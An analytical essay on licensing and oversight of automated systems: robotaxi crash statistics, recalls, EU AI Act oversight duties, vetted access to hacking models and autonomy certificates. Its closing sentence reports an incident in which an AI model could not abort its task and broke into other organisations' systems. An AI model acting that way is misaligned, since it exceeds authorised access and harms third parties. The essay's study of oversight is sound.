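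Aircraft with simplified flight controls could provide a better test once manufacturers can certify them. Sport pilots with 30 hours' experience and private pilots with more training will be able to fly the same helicopter model, with the same software, after the same model-specific endorsement. If the FAA recorded each pilot's hours from the start, researchers could compare the two groups without guessing how much they flew, to see whether the extra training still prevents accidents when the software does most of the flying.

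## Whether testing and crash records can prove a system safe

Researchers will be able to compare the flight records of pilots who fly simplified helicopters, but a driverless taxi has no pilot, so the case for letting its passenger travel without a licence depends on evidence about the car. That evidence comes from testing before the car enters service and from its crash record afterwards. The crash record is more persuasive because it comes from real streets, but its evidence about deaths takes the longest to accumulate.

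### 272 million miles without a death

If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance that a fleet drives *n* miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* reaches about 3, so if a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a fleet must drive about 3/*h* miles without a death, where *h* is the human death rate per mile.

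| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | 1.26 deaths | 238 million |
| United States, 2025 | 1.10 deaths | 272 million |
| United States, first quarter of 2026 | 0.99 deaths | 303 million |
| Surface streets in four Waymo cities, 2021–2024 | 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes | 136 million |

The national rates come from NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) and *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). The latest full-year figure is for 2025. Human drivers have been getting safer, so an automated system must reach a lower fatality rate to match them.

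The last row uses counts from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, the insurers' research institute. The distance depends on the benchmark, and this one halves it because city streets are more dangerous per mile than motorways and because a crash between two cars counts twice when researchers count vehicles instead of deaths.

Proving that an automated fleet is safer than human drivers takes much more driving than proving it is no less safe. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the 2025 human rate, it would have to drive about five billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that it was safer.

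Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the 2025 requirement of 272 million miles without a death. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. One death, whoever caused it, raises the requirement to about 431 million miles. Even a good fleet could easily fail the zero-death test, since one five times as safe as human drivers would have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 272 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical conclusion about deaths.

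### Lesser crashes and newer software

Less severe crashes are more common, so a fleet can be compared with human drivers sooner by using them. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, and 3.77 with any injury. By the same arithmetic, a fleet would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it matches human drivers, but only 800,000 without any injury crash. Nobody expects a robotaxi fleet to avoid every injury crash, but comparing the number of crashes works just as quickly.

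Injury crashes may not predict deaths. Waymo argues that its cars are designed to avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction. This argument is plausible, but it relies on the cars' design rather than their crash record.

Software updates cause a different problem because they can change a robotaxi's driving overnight, while a person drives much the same a month after passing a driving test. Waymo's 2025 recall over school buses covered software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. An update apparently introduced the fault, in which case tens of millions of earlier miles could not have revealed it.

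Discarding all earlier miles after each update would be too strict, though, because no version would last long enough to prove anything about deaths. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in four cities by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring such fleets. Waymo added about 92 million miles in those cities over the next six months, or 3.5 million a week. At that pace, a single version would need a year and a half to reach 272 million miles.

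Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, and points out that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking. It relies on separate tests to approve each new release. Miles from earlier releases are probably still evidence about the parts of the driving that an update doesn't change, but outsiders can't tell which parts those are. If someone published injury crash figures by release, a release that doubled the injury rate would probably stand out within about a month at Waymo's current mileage.

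### Three comparisons with human drivers

The most independent study is by Teoh and colleagues, who read the reports that companies must file with NHTSA about crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. In about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, they counted 64 crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo publishes the most recent comparison, which its own staff produce using peer-reviewed methods. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a third study, which used liability claims.

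| Study | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, four cities, to 2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, five cities, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for location | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
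| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million, four cities | Liability claims against human drivers | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

The 95% figure reflects about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. The claims study also compared Waymo with people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment. The reductions barely changed and were still 86% and 90%.

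The advantage varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against 404 expected, and seven with pedestrians, against 93. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below the expected number, because a robotaxi can avoid hitting others more easily than it can avoid being hit. Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance.

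Waymo calls its data "unequivocal". That seems fair for injury crashes on city streets, where three methods all show a large reduction, but it goes too far for cyclists in the IIHS data. There, Waymo's crash rate was 19% higher than the human one, based on just three crashes, and a sample that small can mislead in either direction. Waymo's larger data set shows 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes.

### Which drivers, and which streets?

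Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of crash. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a 76% reduction, but the underlying rates in the two studies still differ widely.

| Injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
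|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| IIHS analysis, to 2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% fewer |

The human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark is more than five times the rate in the IIHS benchmark. Waymo adds an allowance for injury crashes not reported to the police, which raises its rate by about half. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from geography. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving. Adjusting for location is reasonable, since a quiet suburb is a poor comparison for a robotaxi downtown, but it makes the result depend heavily on a statistical model. Even the combination least favourable to Waymo, which compares its own higher count of its cars' crashes with the lower IIHS benchmark, shows 47% fewer injury crashes.

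Speed also complicates the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Both studies leave out freeways, where Waymo has had some of its most serious problems.

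Crash counts also depend on what gets reported. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the 736 automated-vehicle crashes they studied too minor for a reasonable person to report. A raw count would therefore make robotaxis look far worse than they are. The researchers' judgements were subjective, but they included doubtful cases, which if anything made Waymo look worse.

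Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the same federal data can mislead. Companies tow a robotaxi that cannot restart its automation, even if the damage is slight, so towing is a bad measure of severity. Empty cars also distort the injury figures. About half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside, which Jang estimated explains about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between their crashes and human ones. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deploys have also fallen by 82%, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. That is a good answer, but the injury figures are still not a fair comparison of driving.

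The hardest choice is which human drivers to compare the system with. All three studies compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this average does not make a fleet "safe". For the wedding guest, the realistic alternative to a robotaxi is a taxi driver who is probably sober. Waymo says no public data would allow a comparison with such drivers.

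NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before they can set different premiums for automated and human-driven miles (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

### Tesla and the fleets without mileage

None of this evidence shows whether another company's cars are safe. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers full figures for its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). During the study period, Waymo had 64 reportable driverless crashes and Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 41, but nobody can tell which was safer without Cruise's mileage. Zoox had 10, including crashes with a human supervisor.

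Tesla had driven only about 380,000 miles without a human driver by late July 2026, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a report by Electrek. Human drivers in the IIHS study would have had one or two police-reported crashes over that distance. Even if Tesla had had none, its true crash rate could have been almost twice the human rate. Tesla's customers have driven many more miles with driver assistance, but those miles cannot show how safely the system drives alone, because a person was supervising.

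Jang included every company without knowing its mileage by looking at which vehicle hit the other. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another driver hit them. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal by definition. The ratio was similar without Waymo, at about one to seven, but the sample was small. This suggests that the other fleets also rarely run into the car ahead, though the ratio doesn't measure how often they crash.

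### What approval and testing missed

On 2 October 2023, less than two months after California's regulators allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, a human driver in the city hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but the software did not detect that she was under the car.

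When Cruise recalled 950 cars, it estimated in its report to NHTSA that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million-mile road test would therefore have had at most about a 10% chance of exposing the flaw. An engineer who thought to simulate a pedestrian under the car might have found it in an afternoon. This is the best argument for requiring a thorough safety case as well as mileage.

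Waymo's cars would stop or slow for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive on before the lights went off, breaking a rule that American learner drivers study for the written test. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features that Waymo had designed to keep its cars from holding up buses, and these may have contributed to the fault. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 illegal passes, one of them moments after a student had crossed in front of the car.

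On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a San Antonio road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but kept going. The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive on the day of the incident, but was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

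Delivery drones have had similar failures. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed within minutes of each other in light rain at a test site in Oregon. According to the NTSB's records, their laser sensors gave false height readings, and the software cut the motors as if the drones had landed. A recent software update had made the sensors more vulnerable to rain, and Amazon had left out the physical landing switches that an earlier model carried as a backup. In October 2025, two MK30s flying the same route in Arizona hit the same crane within minutes of each other.

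These cases suggest that the 150-hour test in the FAA's proposed drone rule is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule, passing it shows only that unsafe failures probably happen less than once in 50 hours. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying two hours a day, could have up to four unsafe failures a day and still be consistent with a test that found none. Most of the evidence for safety would have to come from the declared standards.

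### The same mistake, seven times in a day

Those two drones at the crane show how automated failures differ from human ones. A licensed driver who misses a closure sign gives the authorities little evidence about the next driver, but if a robotaxi misses one, every other car with the same software may miss it too.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five incidents in Phoenix on 19 April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In some cases, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

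Shared flaws also weaken the statistics. The 3/*n* rule assumes independent events, but when seven cars make the same mistake on the same day, those mistakes are not independent. The usual margins of error do not allow for a type of storm or a bad update that affects hundreds of cars at once, which a fleet can encounter even after 200 million miles with an excellent record.

However, a single repair can reach every car. Waymo began a software update on 16 June and had installed it on all 3,871 affected cars by 29 June.

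But if a fleet-wide repair is inadequate, the whole fleet can still have the fault. In November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California's DMV banned the company's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated incursions despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site, but it stopped driving on freeways in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of the month it had issued two more recalls, for closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers,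 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The school-bus repair has a similar history. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported NHTSA's statement that every affected car had the new software by 17 November 2025. Yet the Austin school district recorded another illegal pass on 1 December, according to CBT News. Waymo had considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

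Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data over millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". He is right about crash rates, but a single video of a software fault may show what thousands of cars would do in the same place. The flooded car in San Antonio hurt nobody and would hardly affect a crash rate, but it was enough to justify restricting the whole fleet that day.

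### After approval

Approval before use therefore needs further safeguards, the first of which is the company's own monitoring. Waymo caught the flood problem quickly because it could see what its car had detected and done. It also owns every car, so it didn't have to write to owners or wait for them to install anything. A carmaker that sold automated cars to families would find it harder to spot such a problem and to fix it.

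A company will not always notice its own faults or treat them as urgent. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report about one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and the school district supplied many of the other cases. Waymo's cars already had new software by the time of the recall, so the recall was useful less for the repair than for the public record and the questions Waymo had to answer. Recall powers matter more when a company disputes that it has a defect.

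Unlike a software recall, California's freeway ban kept the cars off the roads where they were failing while the rest of the service continued, much as a court might bar a driver from driving at night. It also put the burden on the company to show that its next repair works. A regulator can do this only if the company needs a permit that the regulator can restrict.

Independent investigators can also find out why a crash happened when the company would prefer a more favorable explanation. After the Cruise crash, the California DMV said the company had first shown it video that ended when the car stopped, before it began dragging the pedestrian. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. The NTSB, which neither sells cars nor approves them, is now investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old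 in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

Monitoring depends on good data, and the IIHS president, David Harkey, said the present system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. His researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and read the rest themselves, often with passages blacked out. Jang used an AI model to read the reports instead, which is faster, but it identified the type of crash correctly only 74% of the time. By the time IIHS published its results on crashes up to the end of 2024, Waymo had driven more than 200 million additional miles.

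Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage every month, broken down by location and by whether a person was supervising. This would take little effort, since companies must already know how far their cars have driven. A state that lets people ride without a licence could make this reporting a condition of the permit.

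## What present rules ask of people who use AI agents

A state can make a robotaxi company report its mileage because the company needs a permit, but as of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require a general licence to use an AI agent. An adult with a paid account can give an agent access to her email, files and bank statements without passing a test or telling any authority.

Ordinary law still applies to a person who uses an AI agent. If she tells the agent to break into a neighbour's computer, she can be prosecuted for hacking. Licensed professionals also keep the duties of their profession. For example, the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) says US lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the AI tools they use. A non-lawyer running the same agent has no such duty. Rules written specifically for AI apply mostly to companies.

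### What European employers must do

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets separate duties for the developer, which it calls the "provider", and for the deployer. Its definition of a deployer, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, covers any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". A self-employed bookkeeper who runs an agent on her clients' accounts is therefore a deployer, but she isn't one when she uses the same agent to plan her holiday, even if it can spend her money.

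Article 4 of the Act, on "AI literacy", covers every deployer and developer, however low the risk. When it took effect in February 2025, employers had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, weakened this duty. Employers now need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

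In the preamble to the same law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators reasoned that a strict duty would not suit every kind of company and would burden small ones in particular. That reasoning is fair for a florist whose assistant uses a chatbot to write captions, but a firm whose agent can change the payroll has the same soft duty. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, so the duty may become more definite.

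Articles 14 and 26 require more, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, or as a safety component in some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that reconciles a firm's accounts normally would not.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The developer can build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge must be able to spot anomalies, interpret and override the output, and halt the system in a safe state. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This requirement seems optimistic, since Bainbridge found that even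 motivated people are poor at watching for rare failures.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them support. A company that shortlists applicants with an agent would need someone who understands the ranking and has the power to reject it. The company must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it in the workplace. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and alert the developer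 and the authorities.

The article lets the company decide who is competent. It sets no exam or minimum hours, and overseers do not have to register. The FAA's proposal would similarly let drone companies judge their own operations supervisors. The word "authority" is still useful, because a trainee who notices a bad shortlist can do little if only her manager can stop it.

Neither article applies yet. The Omnibus kept their wording but postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption may not last long for agents, since developers replace the underlying models every few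 months, but that depends on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

### Vetted access to hacking models

AI companies have gone further than governments in checking who their users are. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, but not to the public.

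A week later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a plan to offer similar abilities to organisations and thousands of vetted individuals. The company was moving from restricting what its models do to verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

Both companies now have tiers of access that differ mainly in what a model refuses to do. Any customer can ask for a review of their own code, but the safeguards may block a request to write a working attack. Approved users get fewer refusals, and some can use specialised models unavailable to everyone else.

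The Blue tier of OpenAI's Daybreak scheme covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that repairs work. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, and OpenAI may still turn them down. The Red tier covers authorised attempts to break into systems and is open only to organisations. These organisations need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model released on 5 November. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of customers because of the harm it could do if misused.

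Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Individuals and organisations | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of power grids or flight systems | Organisations | 25 |

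Private companies grant these permissions, so they are not user licences in the strict sense. The closest to a public licence is Specialized Access, for which the US government helps Anthropic review every application.

### Identity, purpose and withdrawal

Vetted access serves several of the purposes of a licence, and its identity checks are the most thorough part. An individual applying to Anthropic needs an original photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and its administrators then choose which employees get access. For the two higher tiers, the organisation must confirm that it runs background checks. If it exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit, so administrators have a good reason to keep the user list short.

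The companies also ask about purpose, which a driving licence does not cover. OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic requires an in-house team applying for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also considers whether anyone could force an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A British firearm certificate also depends on purpose, since the applicant must show a good reason to own the gun.

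Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It requires members, with exceptions for some organisations, to let it keep records of their use so that it can look for misuse. A licensing office has no comparable records of driving, and usually learns about bad driving only after a police stop or a crash. But losing access is a narrower penalty than an EU driving ban, because a user removed by Anthropic can still apply to OpenAI. There appears to be no shared public register of people who have lost access.

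Neither company sets a skills test. Anthropic comes closest in its Red Team tier, where an in-house team must provide its members' professional hacking certificates, public examples of its work, or a redacted report of a test it has done. A small testing firm without stronger credentials needs at least two certified testers. These certificates can be demanding. Candidates for the OSCP, which Anthropic accepts, spend most of a day breaking into practice machines.

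However, the evidence concerns the team, and the organisation can give access to colleagues without a certificate. A certificate may also show that someone can hack by hand, but not that they can supervise an agent that does it for them. The FAA drew the same distinction when it required airline captains to take lessons in simplified aircraft. Applicants for Defense Access mainly prove who they are and describe their work.

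The lack of a skills test makes sense if the main worry is crime, because a skilled criminal would pass one. But without a test, the rules do less to prevent honest mistakes. Suppose an independent researcher mistypes an address and sends an agent to probe a hospital's server instead of his own. He would still have passed checks on his identity and purpose. OpenAI has shifted some of the work of preventing such mistakes to the system by training GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Even if that training works, it protects the hospital only when the researcher has described the scope correctly.

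### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

Utah regulators have let an AI system do a task that normally requires a licensed professional. In January, Deseret News (2026) reported that the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had approved a 12-month trial in which software from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions. The trial relies on a "regulatory mitigation" agreement, under which the state relaxes certain rules for one company for a limited time.

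In a Utah trial, patients can ask an AI system to renew a medicine they already take. The trial covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* adds that the trial excludes controlled drugs, that the system can approve 30 to 90 days' supply, and that it passes the case to a clinician if it detects a clinical concern. Otherwise, it can approve the renewal without a doctor's authorisation.

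Someone with a licence therefore still started the treatment, and the automation only continues it. A clinician is also the fallback, and for many of these drugs there is time to wait for one. The patient needs no medical training, but she must answer the system's questions accurately.

A patient may not know which facts matter. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), officials considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records as a condition of the trial. A record might reveal a kidney problem that the patient had forgotten to mention. The memorandum compares this benefit with the information that prescribers across the United States normally have when they renew a drug. The comparison is sensible because a doctor covering for a colleague may not have the full record either.

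Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure would be more useful if Doctronic also reported how serious the mismatches were, because a missed interaction matters much more than a different dose of a mild drug. Physicians also review the system's output for the first 250 patients. If they found no dangerous renewals, the 3/*n* rule used for robotaxis would show only that such errors probably affect fewer than about 1.2% of patients. If they reviewed 250 patients for each class of drug, the same limit would apply to each class.

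Rarer errors would have to be found later. The state is tracking safety outcomes, costs and patients' access to medicines, and has promised to publish its findings, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology says the trial began in October 2025. If so, the 12 months are over unless the state has extended them.

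This approach could be difficult to move to other states. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's commentary, asks whether the word "prescriber" in existing laws excludes AI unless legislators expressly include it. It also discusses pharmacists, who have their own responsibility for the prescriptions they fill. In Utah, a licensed person may therefore still review a renewal before the patient receives the drug, though the pharmacist probably knows less about the patient's condition than the doctor who used to sign the renewal.

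### Auditors, mandatory tests and standards

Most agents reach the market without prior approval from a public authority. In the United States, the main federal effort to check their developers is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

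Deadlines were added to the accord on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before they have those standards to audit against.

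Auditing a company's controls also differs from certifying its product. An auditor might find that a developer follows its testing procedures without deciding whether a particular agent is safe to use on a payroll system. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that fails an audit has no permit that could be revoked.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes something closer to certification. He calls for laws requiring the leading AI companies to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

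The power to block training would go further than type approval for cars, because officials could intervene before there was a product to approve. But these tests would mainly assess the model, and an agent's risk also depends on what the deployer connects to it. One company can have a model draft payments for a clerk to check, while another lets the same model send the money itself.

Technical standards could help with that difference, but most existing ones address other problems. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data. An agent that uses it to access a company's calendar may still book the wrong meeting. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, lets an organisation get its management of AI certified. In early 2026, the US federal standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards that includes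 security and ways to identify agents.

Standards have more legal weight in Europe, where a developer that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding requirements. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request the necessary standards without undue delay.

### Autonomy certificates

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose certifying how independently an agent may work. They define five levels by what is left for the user to do.

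| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in to approve risky actions or clear obstacles |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with an emergency stop as the only control |

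They treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's ability. A developer could make a highly capable agent ask permission before every payment, which would keep the user in the approver's role no matter how rarely the agent made mistakes.

Feng and colleagues propose that developers submit evidence about an agent to an outside body, which would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may run, given its model, tools and environment. An agent might qualify for level 5 when it tidies copies of files on an isolated computer, but only for level 4 on a live customer database. A significant change to the agent would require a new assessment. To find the right level, they suggest measuring the least human help the agent needs to do a task acceptably.

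The proposed certificate covers the agent together with its tools and setting, which deals with the weakness in testing models alone. It also improves on the SAE levels, which carmakers assign to their own cars. But it doesn't certify the person using the agent, even though most of its levels depend on that person doing something well. At level 4, a bookkeeper might have to approve a change to 40 files of code that she cannot read. Her approval would meet the requirement but add almost no safety. No regulator appears to issue such certificates.

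### Where each duty falls

The table shows who has to act under each measure. In the Utah trial, Doctronic is both deployer and developer.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General licence to use an agent | Apparently none anywhere | None | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 4 | In force, weakened in July | None | Support staff's AI literacy | Support staff's AI literacy |
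| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | Carry out oversight measures that the developer specifies | Design the system for human oversight |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None directly | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs | None |
| Vetted access to hacking models | Running, under company rules | Prove identity if applying alone, stay within authorised work | Choose staff and secure accounts | Vet applicants; Anthropic also monitors use |
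| Utah prescription trial | 12 months, apparently from October 2025 | Give accurate answers | Pass doubtful cases to a clinician | Build the system to detect those cases |
| White House accord | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December | None | None | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor |
| Amodei's proposals | Not law | None | None | Assess risks, accept outside tests |
| Autonomy certificates | Not in use | None | Keep the agent within its certified level | Submit evidence for the certificate |

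## Whether the lessons from vehicles and aircraft apply to AI agents

Current AI rules impose almost no requirements on most people who use agents, which would be reasonable if an agent were like a robotaxi. In transport, the case for not requiring the user to have a licence is most plausible when the machine works in a bounded domain, can stop safely by itself, has a measured safety record, and has an organisation responsible for it. Few laws require all four, but a robotaxi in an American city comes close to meeting them. The case weakens when one is missing, for example if a private owner puts off replacing a cracked sensor.

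### An agent has no service area

A robotaxi company can refuse trips outside its service area, but a general-purpose agent has no equivalent limit, and a user can switch it from one kind of work to another by typing a sentence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions taken by customers' agents using the company's Claude models. About half were software engineering. The rest included booking restaurants, retrieving patients' medical records and moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory, though some of these may have been simulations.

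A supplier can restrict an agent to a specific domain, as Doctronic did in Utah by limiting its system to repeat prescriptions. A narrow product can therefore meet this condition even though the general model it runs on cannot.

An agent's user also keeps more of the job than a taxi passenger does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A taxi passenger also chooses the destination, but that choice usually makes little difference to the danger to other people. With an agent, the goal and the permissions largely determine what can go wrong. An agent that can only read a bank statement might leak it, while one that can also make transfers might empty the account.

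### Stopping halfway through the wages

A car that stops in a motorway lane is in a dangerous place, but it is no longer moving. An AI agent that stops halfway through a payroll may leave five people paid and three unpaid. If it stopped after sending a payment but before recording it, the next run may send the money again. Programmers can design some tasks so that they either finish or change nothing, but that is difficult once the money has reached another bank.

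Most actions an AI agent takes are easier to undo than those of a driver or pilot. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a week would take about eight irreversible ones, and the product's designer needs to know which actions those are.

Agents also have something like a transition demand. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although it may not have stopped at the right moments. An agent also needs a way to quit its task, and one without it should probably fail approval, as a car without a brake would. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a model could not abort its task and went on to break into other organisations' systems.

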